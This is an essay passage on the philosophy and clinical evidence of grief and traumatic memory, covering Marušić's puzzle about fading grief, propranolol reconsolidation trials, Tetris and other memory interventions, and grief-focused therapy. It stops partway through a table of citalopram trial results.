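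Aaron Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks Moller has missed what really dismays people, which is the fear that they will stop caring about the person they loved. *Love, Grief, and Resilience* (2023) defends resilience against both objections. Smuts would be right to be dismayed if recovery meant no longer caring, but people often recover and still care. Parents whose daughter moves abroad usually miss her less sharply after a year without loving her any less.

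### Marušić's puzzle

Berislav Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, begins with his mother, who died suddenly at 55. He was convinced that his life would always be full of pain over her death. Within a few weeks he was living more or less as before. He still loved her, and he did not think he was wrong to grieve less, but he could not explain why. His puzzle consists of four claims that are each plausible but hard to believe together:

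1. Grief is a response to a reason.
2. His reason was his mother's death.
3. Her death has not changed.
4. He is not wrong to grieve less as time passes.

The obvious explanation is that he had work to do and children to look after. Marušić calls this the wrong kind of reason. It shows that grieving less would be good for him, but not that he has less to grieve about. A man who believed his business was sound because the belief helped him sleep would be making a similar mistake.

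The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, writing about her mother's death, gave a better explanation. The bereaved slowly stop expecting to see the dead person at dinner or to ring them in the evening, and the person becomes less central to their lives. Marušić accepts this as part of the answer. But his grief faded much faster than his love, and his mother missing the birth of her grandchildren seemed like one more thing to grieve.

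He rejects four other solutions. If the reason for grief never expires, someone stuck in grief for decades is responding rationally and everyone else is failing to. If time itself weakens the reason, a man who wakes from a ten-year coma and learns that his mother died in the crash that injured him should be relieved that it happened so long ago, but he wouldn't be. If grief is the healing of an injury, the mourner has to think of himself as a patient, and then he is no longer thinking about the person who died. And if grief is work, it is an unusual kind, since he stopped grieving while his mother was still dead, whereas a gardener stops weeding because the weeds are gone.

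Marušić concludes that people are left with a "double vision". He sees only a reason to grieve when he thinks about his mother, but a creature that needs to recover when he thinks about himself, and he can't hold both views at once. In a later essay, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he compares this to designing a character for the game Dungeons & Dragons. A good designer would make the character sensitive enough to have friends and resilient enough to survive the next battle if one of them died. But the character would be thinking about the friend, not about the need to recover. Marušić concludes that it is reasonable for grief to fade, although there are no reasons for it to do so.

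Moller (2025) gives a less mysterious answer in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*. He thinks faded grief often no longer fits the loss, but that emotions have to reset, as an alarm does, to respond to anything new. A father who never stopped feeling that all was lost after one child died would be slow to notice that another was in trouble. Moller compares this to other limits on feeling, such as our inability to feel a thousand times worse about ten thousand deaths than about ten. He also denies that his view requires anyone to grieve forever, because people may always weigh practical reasons against fit.

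Moller and Marušić disagree about whether faded grief is a failure to respond to the loss, but neither thinks people should try to stop grief from fading. Marušić's 2022 book *On the Temporality of Emotions* treats the puzzle as a general feature of people's mental lives and also covers anger, according to New Books Network. Liz's anger at the girls at school, for example, may fade even though what they did to her will always have been wrong.

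### How much reason a fitting feeling gives

If grief is worth keeping because it fits the loss, and the loss is permanent, then everyone who recovers has done something wrong, which hardly anyone believes. But if it is all right for grief to fade by itself, people who oppose a pill that makes it fade have to explain why using the pill is worse.

The best answer from those who think grief is worth keeping is the case of the man in the coma, who still has all his grieving to do after ten years. Marušić infers that if people have less reason to grieve later on, it is because they have already grieved. Menand's pill would let the widow feel now as she will in six months, but without the grieving in between, so she would be rather like the man who has just woken up. This is a serious objection to taking the pill on the first day, but a much weaker one in the fifth month, and it hardly applies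 to a sleeping tablet that leaves her able to grieve in the daytime.

People who want to end grief might tell a widow that she would feel better without it, or that her son needs her. Both may be true, but neither makes her loss any smaller, and she may reasonably feel that they have changed the subject from her husband to herself.

Still, a reason that doesn't justify a feeling can justify an action. Someone at a funeral may find a remark funny and have an excellent reason not to laugh. In the same way, the widow can think her grief is entirely fitting and still have good reason to take a pill, go for a walk or ask an assistant for help.

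She then has to weigh how fitting her grief is against how painful it is. Kahane thinks that reasons to feel an emotion usually take priority over reasons to avoid its unpleasantness. Few people would think it right to go on a pleasant holiday if it would prevent them from grieving for someone they loved. But he accepts easing grief that is longer or stronger than the loss warrants, and he suggests that beyond some level of suffering, the reasons to grieve may no longer take priority. He also points out that inborn temperament strongly affects how people feel, so the amount of grief someone feels without a pill isn't always fitting.

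Another test of this reason's strength is a hypothetical pill that causes grief. If fit is a reason to keep grief, it should also be a reason to acquire it. Kahane accepts this, and notes that people count it as an achievement when someone finally grieves for a childhood loss after years of therapy. So the Mary who barely grieves may have some reason to take the pill. But if she was content and looking after her children, hardly anyone would insist that she take it. Fit therefore gives her a modest reason to grieve, and it is up to her how much weight to give it.

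In the widow's case, this argument counts most against preventing her grief altogether, or ending it before she has taken in what she lost. It gives much less support to any particular amount of pain, since nobody knows what amount would be fitting. She has been grieving for two months and would lose almost nothing by having one quiet evening.

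## What treatments for traumatic memories change

Menand could choose his pill's effects because it is imaginary, but the effects of real drugs have to be tested. People debating memory dampening often assume that a drug like propranolol takes away the pain of a memory and leaves the facts alone, and then argue about whether anyone should want that. Researchers have run many trials on whether such drugs ease the pain, because trials nearly always measure symptoms, but they have rarely tested what patients remember afterwards.

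Most of the trials involve PTSD or a phobia, so they are less relevant to the widow than to, say, a cyclist who was hit by a van two years ago and still hears the brakes whenever he tries to sleep.

### Propranolol in the first hours

Some doctors have given propranolol within hours of a trauma, hoping to prevent PTSD. Others have given it months or years later, when the patient recalls the event, hoping to disrupt reconsolidation.

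The trials of early treatment are very small. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol*, describe one in which 41 emergency patients started taking propranolol or a placebo within six hours of a trauma, continued for ten days and then tapered off. A month later, one of ten people in the propranolol group (10%) and six of twenty in the placebo group (30%) had PTSD. By three months the difference had nearly disappeared, with rates of 11% and 13%.

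In a French study, one of 11 patients who took propranolol for a week had PTSD two months later, compared with three of eight who refused it. People who refuse a drug may differ from those who accept it in ways that affect their recovery.

An American team screened 5,062 injured patients to find 48 who could take part, and gave them propranolol, the epilepsy drug gabapentin or a placebo. The trial found neither drug better than placebo. Li and colleagues count it in propranolol's favour because symptoms fell over time in the group that took the drug, but symptoms usually fall in the months after an injury. A fourth team gave a higher dose of propranolol for 19 days. The benefit it reported came from a comparison made after the fact, among patients who had taken their pills reliably. Five weeks after the trauma, those on propranolol had weaker physical reactions when they imagined it again.

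Even a drug that worked would be hard to use this early. Burback and colleagues point out that most people who go through a trauma never develop PTSD. Doctors would have to medicate many people who would recover anyway, or predict on the first night who would not. The President's Council doubted that anyone could make that prediction, and these trials give no reason to think the Council was wrong.

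### A session with propranolol, step by step

The later treatment has a fairly standard form. The psychologist Alain Brunet developed it in Montreal, and it now has a trademarked name, Reconsolidation Therapy. If the cyclist signed up, this is roughly what would happen:

1. A nurse checks his pulse and blood pressure. People with asthma, low blood pressure or certain heart conditions can't take the drug.
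2. He swallows the propranolol. *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* works out the dose in the two main trials for someone who weighs 80 kilograms: about 54 milligrams of a fast-acting form and 80 of a slow-release one.
3. He waits for about 90 minutes while the drug takes effect.
4. In the first session, he writes a page about the worst moments of the accident. He writes in the first person and the present tense, and includes at least five bodily sensations: "I am lying on the road. My hands are shaking and I can't get my breath."
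5. He comes back once a week for five more weeks. Each time he takes the drug, waits, and reads the page aloud to a therapist, which takes between three and 25 minutes.
6. The therapist asks whether he wants to change the account or add anything that has been bothering him. There is no discussion of what the accident means or whose fault it was.

The patient takes propranolol before recalling the accident because the drug needs more than an hour to reach its peak in the blood. This timing makes the results harder to interpret. If he gets better, propranolol may have disrupted how the memory was stored again, as the theory predicts. Or it may have kept his heart from racing while he read about the accident, so he learned that he could bear to read about it.

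### Two trials that disagree

In Brunet's main trial, *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (2018), his team randomly assigned 60 adults with long-standing PTSD to six weekly sessions with either propranolol or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which.

On a symptom questionnaire, the propranolol group improved by 14.58 points more than the placebo group. The questionnaire lists 17 symptoms, such as disturbing dreams and feeling jumpy, and patients rate how much each one has bothered them from 1 to 5. Totals range from 17 to 85, and patients who score 45 or more need clinical attention. Most patients would notice a 14.58-point difference, which is like moving down one step, say from "quite a bit" to "moderately", on about 15 of the 17 symptoms.

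Clinicians who interviewed the patients also saw a difference, though it was smaller, at 11.5 points on a scale that goes up to 136. Six months later, the propranolol group scored 52.0 and the placebo group scored 69.2 (Psychiatric News, 2018). But many patients did not receive the whole treatment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only 15 people in each group completed the full protocol.

*Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD* (Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with 66 patients at three French hospitals. Only four patients taking propranolol and four taking the placebo dropped out during treatment. Scores on the same questionnaire fell by 17.1 points with propranolol and 18.9 with the placebo. A week after the last session, 61% of the propranolol group and 66% of the placebo group no longer had PTSD.

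The French patients got much better, but the drug added nothing. The biggest difference between the two trials is in their placebo groups, which improved by about 19 points in France and only about 5 in Montreal. Roullet and colleagues suggest that reading the account aloud six times, in a safe place with sympathetic staff, may itself have been a treatment. No group went without the sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the reading from the effects of attention, hope or time. Time alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the patients had lived with their trauma for six years on average.

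Propranolol may have had a delayed benefit for the patients who started with the worst symptoms. Those who had taken it kept improving over the next three months, while those on placebo worsened. But this was an exploratory comparison of about thirty people, and the two groups' scores at three months did not differ significantly. Outside PTSD, *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* also found no lasting advantage over placebo in patients who took the drug around the time of dental treatment.

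### Nepal and Paris

The method is appealing partly because it is short and easy to teach. Brunet, Sapkota and colleagues tested it at a health post in rural Nepal, where two nurses ran the sessions (*Tackling the global problem of traumatic stress in low-income countries*, 2021). Most of the 46 patients had PTSD from experiences in the country's civil war, such as torture or the killing of a relative. Half had six weekly sessions with propranolol, and the others took paroxetine, a standard antidepressant for PTSD, every day for 26 weeks.

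Both groups improved greatly. After seven weeks, only two people in the propranolol group and five in the paroxetine group still scored above the cut-off for PTSD, and the groups did not differ significantly at any point. A patient might well prefer taking six pills to taking pills for six months. But the trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how much either drug contributed, and it was too small to establish that the two treatments are equally effective.

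After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Nice in 2015 and 2016, French hospitals needed to treat many people at once. In *Paris MEM*, Brunet, Ayrolles and colleagues (2019) set out a plan to train clinicians in two days and compare the new sessions with each hospital's usual treatment, such as antidepressants or psychotherapy. trials.co lists 364 participants, several times as many as in any other trial of the method. But patients chose their own treatment and knew which one they were getting. Those who volunteer for a new therapy may be more hopeful, or more desperate, than those who decline it, and a large sample doesn't remove that problem. In a small study from the project, *Memory reconsolidation impairment using the β-adrenergic receptor blocker propranolol reduces nightmare severity*, Mallet, Chick and colleagues found that patients' nightmares became milder, and called for a randomised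 trial to confirm the result.

Meta-analyses of propranolol trials have produced conflicting results. Li and colleagues pooled seven studies with 251 people and found that propranolol cut the risk of a poor outcome by about a third (relative risk 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). That figure is hard to use because it combines people who had just been hurt with people who had had PTSD for years, and placebo comparisons with a comparison to paroxetine. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inadequate to make propranolol a reliable treatment. In *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite another meta-analysis, by Raut and colleagues, which also included seven studies of symptoms and found no significant benefit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues consider the evidence too weak for routine use.

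The method therefore remains experimental. ctis.eu's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the reconsolidation therapy in a clinical population* describes a more useful trial, still recruiting, which will compare the method with an established therapy in 68 patients with severe PTSD. Trying it at home with a relative's heart pills is dangerous, because an overdose of propranolol can kill. The drug's use is disputed even for anxiety, a much more common reason to take it. Bone (2026) reports in *Pharmacy regulator and royal college call on NICE* that four health organisations have asked NICE, the body that writes England's treatment guidelines, to make clear that it does not recommend propranolol for anxiety disorders.

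### Spiders, two days later

A treatment's effect may depend on what the person does afterwards. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 69 people with a diagnosed spider phobia. Each stood in front of an open terrarium for a few minutes, with their hands on a glass box at its entrance, while a researcher sprayed the tarantula inside with water to make it move. The participants then took 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo.

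Two days later, one group given propranolol and another given a placebo tried to get as close as they could to a tarantula and a house spider. A third group, also given propranolol, did this only after four weeks.

At first propranolol was no better than placebo, because both groups became less afraid. Over the following year, the people who had taken propranolol and met spiders again after two days got closer to the tarantula than either of the other groups. Those who had taken propranolol but waited four weeks to meet spiders again did no better than the placebo group.

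Peters and colleagues think people need to discover soon after taking propranolol that they can now cope. Someone who has always thought "I can't be in a room with a spider" has to be in a room with one before that belief changes. Their explanation fits the results, but no placebo group waited four weeks, so the experiment can't show whether facing a spider early helps more after propranolol than after a placebo. Propranolol also didn't lower heart rate or blood pressure more than the placebo did, so it may not have had its usual effect on the body.

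Nobody has run the same experiment with accident victims. If the treatment worked the same way for them, the cyclist would have to go back to the junction within days of his session, and an assistant that planned him a route around it could prevent the treatment from working.

### After a partner's betrayal

The heartbreak research that worried Wilkinson used almost the same procedure. In *Treatment of adjustment disorder stemming from romantic betrayal using memory reactivation*, Lonergan, Saumier and colleagues (2022) recruited 61 people whose partners had cheated on them or suddenly left. The participants waited four weeks, then had five weekly sessions with propranolol.

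Their distress stayed at about 51 during the wait, on a scale from 0 to 88 where 33 suggests possible PTSD. After the five sessions, the 48 people who finished averaged 18. Four months later, the 35 whom the researchers could still reach averaged about 19.

That is a striking improvement, especially since the betrayals had happened about four years earlier on average, but the study doesn't show that propranolol caused it. The study had no placebo group, and the French patients with PTSD had improved a great deal on a placebo. People on a waiting list may also put off getting better because they expect help soon. Lonergan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the study as groundwork for a proper trial.

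This matters for Wilkinson's worry about medicalisation. If most of the benefit comes from telling a kind listener each week what happened, the sessions are much closer to what friends do for each other.

### What patients still remember

None of these trials compared what patients remembered with an independent record, such as a police report on the cyclist's accident. The claim that propranolol leaves memory of the facts intact is based mainly on laboratory experiments like Kindt's, in which people had to remember that a picture meant a shock, which is much simpler than remembering an assault.

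The closest evidence from patients comes from *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations* (Taïb, Birmes and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 46 people with PTSD answered 19 questions about their memory of the trauma before and after six sessions with propranolol or a placebo. The answers did not differ between the two groups. In both groups, people whose symptoms improved also tended to find the memory less intense and to feel less as though they were going back in time.

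A person who wanted dampening would hope for roughly this result. The cyclist would still know that the van hit him, but he would no longer feel as if he were back lying in the road. The result is also relevant to Leuenberger's worry that a dampened memory might stop feeling like one's own. In PTSD, the sense of being back in the event is part of the illness, so losing some of it is not necessarily a loss of authenticity.

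But the questionnaire measured how a memory feels, and a person can feel sure of a memory that is wrong, so it could miss a subtle loss of detail. A large gap would probably have been obvious, since patients read out their accounts every week and could add details. These readings could also introduce errors, if a patient guessed at a detail in the second week and had read it aloud four more times by the sixth. A small error would hardly matter for most patients, but it could matter for a witness waiting to testify.

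### Therapies that go towards the memory

The established treatments for PTSD also reduce the pain of a memory, and they do it by having the patient approach it.

In *prolonged exposure*, the patient repeatedly describes the trauma aloud in detail and listens to recordings of the account between sessions. The patient also gradually returns to safe places and activities that have become frightening. The cyclist might stand near the junction, then walk across it, and eventually ride through it.

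*Cognitive processing therapy* focuses on beliefs. The therapist helps the patient check thoughts such as "I should have seen the van coming" against what the patient knew at the time. This is reappraisal constrained by the facts. In *eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing* (EMDR), the patient holds the memory in mind while following the therapist's moving fingers with their eyes.

In their joint 2023 guideline, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommended prolonged exposure, cognitive processing therapy and EMDR, and preferred them to drugs. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guideline recommends the first two strongly and EMDR somewhat less strongly. In a 2016 review of the trials, Karen Cusack and colleagues found that these therapies reduced symptoms by about one standard deviation or more compared with control groups. They calculated that for every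 four people treated, at least one would lose a diagnosis they would otherwise have kept.

For comparison, Roullet and colleagues put the advantage of the usual antidepressants over placebo at 0.23 of a standard deviation. These numbers probably overstate the gap between therapy and drugs, because many of the therapy trials used a waiting list as the control, and people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment.

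The therapies usually take six to twelve sessions of ninety minutes, and many people drop out. Brunet, Ayrolles and colleagues state that about two-thirds of patients benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy, the family to which most of these treatments belong, but that half of those who benefit relapse within a year. They were arguing for a rival treatment, so these figures may be too pessimistic. Trained therapists are also scarce. Roullet and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 5% of people treated for anxiety in the community got any exposure-based therapy. For people whom other treatments have failed, *Talking about trauma doesn’t always help. Brain scans show one reason why* (Agathos, Putica and Steward, 2026) points to emerging evidence for therapy with MDMA or ketamine.

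In the usual theory, exposure therapy leaves the old memory unchanged and teaches the brain a second one, that the junction is safe today. *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* treats this as a limitation because the old fear can come back, but someone who wants to keep an honest memory of what happened might see it as an advantage. The President's Council would probably have approved of these therapies, since the patient has to face the memory and work through it. Yet a patient who does well can say calmly, "Yes, I was there," which is the result the council feared from a drug. If that calm is acceptable after twelve sessions of therapy, it can't be the reason to object to a drug that produces it.

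### When talking straight away did harm

For years many organisations believed that everyone should talk about a trauma as soon as possible, so they offered *psychological debriefing*. Within days of a disaster or accident, a counsellor would take people through what had happened, what they had thought and how they had felt, usually in one session, whether or not they had symptoms.

In 1997 Jonathan Bisson and colleagues published a trial of debriefing for 133 people in hospital with burns. Thirteen months later, 26% of those offered debriefing had PTSD, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress to begin with, which may explain some of the gap.

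A trial with road accident victims leaves less room for other explanations. Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs followed them for three years and reported the results in 2000. Patients who had many intrusive memories at the start and tried hard to avoid reminders mostly recovered without debriefing. Similar patients who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later. A Cochrane review of the trials then found no evidence that a single session prevented PTSD, and advised organisations to stop making debriefing compulsory. Since 2018, NICE has told doctors not to offer it to prevent or treat PTSD.

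Nobody knows exactly why debriefing failed. A single session may stir up the memory when it is rawest and end before the fear subsides, whereas in prolonged exposure the patient goes back to the memory until it does. Debriefing was also given to everyone, including the majority who would have recovered anyway. Early help can still be useful. NICE recommends several sessions of trauma-focused therapy in the first month for people who already have serious symptoms.

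If the cyclist had written to an assistant on the night of the accident, it could have listened to as much as he wanted to say. The idea that talking is healthy would not have been a good reason to press him for the whole story.

### Tetris after a reminder

Some newer methods need neither a drug nor a detailed account of the trauma. The best known uses the computer game Tetris, in which the player rotates falling blocks to fit them together. The person briefly recalls the worst image from the trauma, then plays for about twenty minutes. Traumatic memories often return as images, and people can picture only so much at once. The idea is that the game competes with the image while the brain is storing it.

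In 2018, Lalitha Iyadurai, Emily Holmes and colleagues tested whether playing Tetris reduces intrusive memories in 71 people who had come to an emergency department after a road accident. Those who played had about 62% fewer intrusive memories over the next week than those who filled in a log of their activities at the hospital. In 2024, a Swedish team led by Marie Kanstrup reported a trial with 144 healthcare workers who had distressing memories of their work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five weeks after a guided session, the typical person in the Tetris group had one intrusive memory a week, compared with five in the control group, which had listened to a podcast.

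*Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*, a meta-analysis, lists this kind of task among three promising methods. Another is hydrocortisone, a stress hormone that doctors give soon after the trauma. The third is a talking treatment called Reconsolidation of Traumatic Memories, in which patients imagine watching the event as a film from a distance, then running it backwards. This treatment produced large effects in veterans, but the trials were at high risk of bias. The reviewers say they can't tell whether any of the three methods works by changing how the brain stores a memory.

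The evidence that factual memory survives treatment is better for Tetris than for propranolol. Alex Lau-Zhu, Richard Henson and Emily Holmes showed volunteers distressing film clips and tested them later. Those who had played Tetris had fewer unwanted images of the clips but recognised scenes from them just as well as the others. This directly tested whether intrusive images can be reduced without losing knowledge of what happened, although watching a film differs from living through a trauma, and recognising a scene is easier than describing it.

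The effect is narrow. Having fewer intrusive images would help the cyclist sleep, but would not change his belief that the accident was his fault.

### Practising not thinking about it

Therapists usually advise against pushing thoughts away. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson questioned this advice in 2023. They trained 120 adults online for three days. Each participant listed specific fears about the future, with a reminder word for each. Some then practised looking at these words without thinking about the fears, and others did the same with neutral events.

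Participants remembered the suppressed fears less well and found them less vivid and frightening. The fears did not come back stronger. Three months later, some of the improvement in their mood remained, mainly among people who had been more anxious or had shown signs of post-traumatic stress.

This training differs somewhat from the avoidance that therapists warn about, because participants looked straight at the reminder. A man who can see a van and put the memory out of his mind is better off than one who never leaves the house. But the training dealt with events that might happen, so it provides little evidence about whether someone can safely suppress a memory of an event that did happen. It also reduced what participants remembered, so we can't assume it would leave memory of the facts intact.

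### Sounds played during sleep

Sleeping people can still hear quiet sounds, and a sound connected with a memory can prompt the brain to replay that memory. In 2024 Tao Xia, Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues used this to interfere with unpleasant memories. Their 37 volunteers learned to link nonsense words with disturbing pictures, and the next evening linked some of the same words with pleasant pictures. The researchers played the words softly while the volunteers slept. Afterwards, they were worse at recalling the disturbing pictures that went with those words, and the pleasant pictures came to mind more often.

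This method comes closest to erasure of all those discussed here, because it weakened people's recall of the pictures themselves. But they had known those pictures for only a day or so. The cyclist's accident happened two years ago and is connected with his job, his scars and an insurance claim, and there is no evidence that playing a few sounds at night could weaken his memory of it.

A Dutch team has instead used sleep to strengthen what patients learn in therapy, without trying to make them forget the trauma. Anna van der Heijden and colleagues gave 33 patients with PTSD a session of EMDR accompanied by clicking sounds, and replayed the clicks to about half of them that night. Those patients later showed less avoidance when they listened to an account of their trauma. The study was too small to show whether replaying the sounds helps people recover from PTSD.

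## What helps people after a death, and what does not

Treatments for PTSD mostly aim to reduce fear. The cyclist can learn that the junction is safe by going back to it, but no such visit could show the widow that her husband is alive. Treatments for grief therefore have to be judged on separate evidence, starting with what happens to bereaved people who get no treatment.

### How grief usually runs

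Most studies of grief begin after the death, so they can't show whether someone who is depressed a year later was already depressed before it. *Resilience to loss and chronic grief* (Bonanno, 2002) used interviews with 205 people from several years before their husband or wife died, and again from six and 18 months afterwards. The most common pattern was resilience, with little distress at any stage. It was fairly uncommon for distress to rise sharply and then slowly fade, which most people think of as normal. Some people had been depressed before the death and stayed depressed, and some felt better after the death than before it.

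In *Are there gender differences in prolonged grief trajectories?*, Lundorff, Bonanno and colleagues (2020) used official registers to find people around the Danish city of Aarhus who had just lost a spouse. They asked 857 of them about 12 symptoms of grief, such as longing and numbness, at two, six and 11 months after the death. They found four typical courses of grief.

| Course over the first year | Share of people | Average number of symptoms at two months |
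|---|---|---|
| Few symptoms throughout | 64.4% | 2.2 |
| A moderate number, hardly changing | 20.4% | 4.5 |
| Many at first, then a steady fall | 8.4% | 6.6 |
| Many throughout | 6.8% | 7.8 |

Two months after the death, people who later recovered from severe grief had nearly as many symptoms as people who did not. So if the widow feels terrible now, nobody can say with much confidence whether she will recover. The Danish volunteers were 70 years old on average and most had lost their spouses to illness, so the proportion in each group could be quite different for younger people or after violent deaths.

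A longer Danish study, *Grief trajectories and long-term health effects in bereaved relatives* (2025), followed 1,735 relatives of terminally ill patients from before the death until three years after it. Throughout that time, 670 had few grief symptoms and 107 (6%) had many. Over the next seven years, the relatives with many symptoms died at nearly twice the rate of those with few, and were much more likely to take antidepressants. They had also used more health care before the patient died, so grief may not explain all of these differences.

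### Why estimates of prolonged grief disorder differ

Published estimates of how many bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder range from about 3% to more than 24%. Much of the difference comes from who takes part. *Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Comtesse, Smid and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies from 16 countries. The average prevalence was 5% in samples chosen to represent a population and 16% in samples of volunteers. People with severe grief are more likely to volunteer for a study of grief.

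The newest dispute is over how common prolonged grief disorder was during the pandemic. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, pooled 13 studies and estimated the rate at 24%, but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, replied that at least ten of those studies had used volunteers, six had used questionnaires designed for older definitions, and one Chinese sample with very high rates seemed to have been counted twice. He puts the rate in representative samples at 3% to 4%.

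Eisma's criticisms are convincing, but his figure doesn't measure the widow's chances of having the disorder a year after the death. In the two representative German samples that Comtesse and colleagues list, the average time since the loss was about nine years in one and eleven in the other, so many people who once had the disorder would have recovered. *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of bereaved carers in which 7.3% had the disorder at six months and 1.9% at three years. In another study, which used a looser definition, the rate fell from 20.9% to 2.5% over four years. Some of these people may have had treatment, but the disorder evidently often ends.

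Nafarieh and colleagues examined 81 ways researchers had applied the ICD-11 criteria for prolonged grief disorder, and only eight followed the manual without changes. Most left out the requirement that grief exceed the norms of the person's culture.

The rate of the disorder also varies widely with the kind of death. In one study that Comtesse and colleagues include, 35.5% of Chinese parents who had lost their only child probably had the disorder. For older people whose spouse has died of an illness, a reasonable estimate is about 5% to 7% after a year.

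### Facing the loss and rebuilding a life

The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut published the dual-process model in 1999, partly because they thought older theories focused too much on the dead person and too little on everything else that changes after a death.

In the model, a mourner spends some of her time on the loss itself. The widow rereads her husband's messages, cries, and goes over his last night. At other times she deals with how his death has changed her life. She has to learn how the boiler works, sit alone at parents' evening and get used to ticking "widowed" on forms. Stroebe and Schut call the first kind of coping loss-oriented and the second restoration-oriented. Restoration does not always give her a break from grief, since sitting alone at parents' evening may be the worst hour of her week. People also need time off from both kinds of coping.

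On this model, healthy grieving moves between the two, so the same act can be useful or harmful. An evening of television gives the widow a rest, but if she does nothing else for a year, she is avoiding her grief.

The model is a persuasive description of how people grieve, but it is harder to test. It doesn't specify how much of each kind of coping a person needs, so almost any mixture could count as moving between them. In an experiment reported in 1997, Schut and colleagues gave distressed widows and widowers counselling that dealt with either emotions or practical problems. The men gained more from the emotional counselling and the women from the practical kind. One explanation is that each group benefited from the kind of coping it was neglecting. But when Dale Lund, Michael Caserta and colleagues compared support groups based on the model with conventional ones, people in both improved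 about equally.

### Keeping a bond with the dead

For much of the twentieth century, therapists followed Freud in thinking that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead before they could love anyone else. In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that many healthy mourners keep a relationship with the person who died but change its form. A widow might ask herself what her husband would have thought of a school, cook his soup on his birthday, or talk to him in the car.

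Whether keeping a bond with the dead person helps seems to depend on the kind of bond. In a 2005 review, Stroebe and Schut concluded that neither keeping bonds nor giving them up was generally better. Nigel Field and colleagues found in 1999 that widowed people who drew comfort from fond memories were less distressed, while those who relied heavily on the dead person's possessions for comfort recovered more slowly. But a man may sleep with his late wife's coat every night because his grief is severe, so the coat may not be what slows his recovery. The same problem will arise in judging griefbots.

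Nothing in this evidence suggests that the widow must stop loving her husband or talking to him to recover, though a common fear about treatment is that getting better means letting go of the person who died.

### Whether everyone must work through it

Freud also introduced psychology to grief work, the belief that mourners must confront the loss bit by bit or suffer later. The President's Council relied on a similar idea when it worried that drugs would let people avoid coping.

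The Danish studies give little sign that people who show little grief early on often break down later, which we would expect if the idea were true of everyone. The 670 relatives with few symptoms still had few after three years. In a group of 122 people, symptoms peaked six months after the death, but the earlier measurement was taken before the death, so they may have started grieving when the person died.

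Margaret and Wolfgang Stroebe tested the idea more directly in 1991 by following widows and widowers for two years. Widows who avoided confronting their loss were no more depressed at the end than those who faced it, though widowers who avoided it did somewhat worse. Margaret Stroebe and colleagues later asked recently bereaved people to write about their feelings, and this didn't speed their recovery.

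Avoidance does seem to matter for people who are stuck in grief. People with severe grief avoid more reminders, but this alone proves little, because the more a reminder hurts, the more reason they have to avoid it. A 2014 experiment by Richard Bryant and colleagues is better evidence. All 80 participants had prolonged grief disorder and were offered ten sessions of group therapy. Each also had four individual sessions, in which some repeatedly described the death and others received supportive counselling. Among those who finished treatment, about 15% of the people who described the death still had the disorder six months later, compared with 38% of those who received counselling.

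The council's advice to work through painful memories suits some people very well, but they are a minority. The widow's sister, who cried at the funeral and was back at choir practice the next week, probably won't have problems later as a result.

### Grief-focused therapy, session by session

Katherine Shear, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, developed the best-tested treatment for people who are stuck. She called it complicated grief treatment, after an older name for severe, lasting grief. Shear, Reynolds and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief*, set out its 16 weekly sessions. For the man whose wife died 11 months ago, who longs for her all day and no longer sees his friends, they would go roughly like this:

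1. **Sessions 1 to 3.** He tells the therapist about his marriage and his wife's death, and learns how grief can get stuck. He starts a daily record of how strong his grief is and what sets it off. He also begins to think about what he would want from life if his grief were less intense, and brings a friend or relative to one session.
2. **Sessions 4 to 9.** He closes his eyes and describes the moment he learned that she had died, as if it were happening now. The therapist records this, helps him reflect on it and then helps him set it aside. He listens to the recording at home. He also starts going back to places he has avoided, perhaps first walking past the restaurant where they ate on Fridays and later having a meal there. He brings in photographs and talks about good and bad memories of her.
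3. **Session 10.** He and the therapist review his progress and decide what still needs work.
4. **Sessions 11 to 16.** He holds an imaginary conversation with his wife, in which he speaks to her and then answers as she might have done. He continues with whatever is unfinished, including his plans.

The treatment combines most of the ideas above. Revisiting the death deals with the loss, and the work on his plans deals with restoration. The imaginary conversation uses his bond with his wife. Unlike dampening the memory with a drug, the treatment requires him to think hard about what happened and what she meant to him.

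### Therapy, an antidepressant, or both

Shear and colleagues tested this therapy and citalopram, a common antidepressant, in 395 adults at four American centres. Half of the participants had been bereaved for more than 2.3 years, and two-thirds also had major depression. The researchers randomly assigned participants to citalopram or a placebo, and also gave half of each group the therapy.

Everyone also saw a clinician regularly about the pills. The clinician explained grief, listened sympathetically and encouraged them to resume normal activities, but did not use the therapy's special techniques.

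The main outcome was whether an interviewer judged, after 20 weeks, that the person's distress and difficulties from grief were "much improved" or "very much improved". Interviewers didn't know who had received therapy. They also asked about suicidal thoughts, which about 26% to 32% of the people in each group had at the start.

| Treatment, alongside supportive visits | Much or very much improved | Still had suicidal thoughts |
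|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 54.8% | 19.0% |
| Citalopram | 69.3% | 17.7% |
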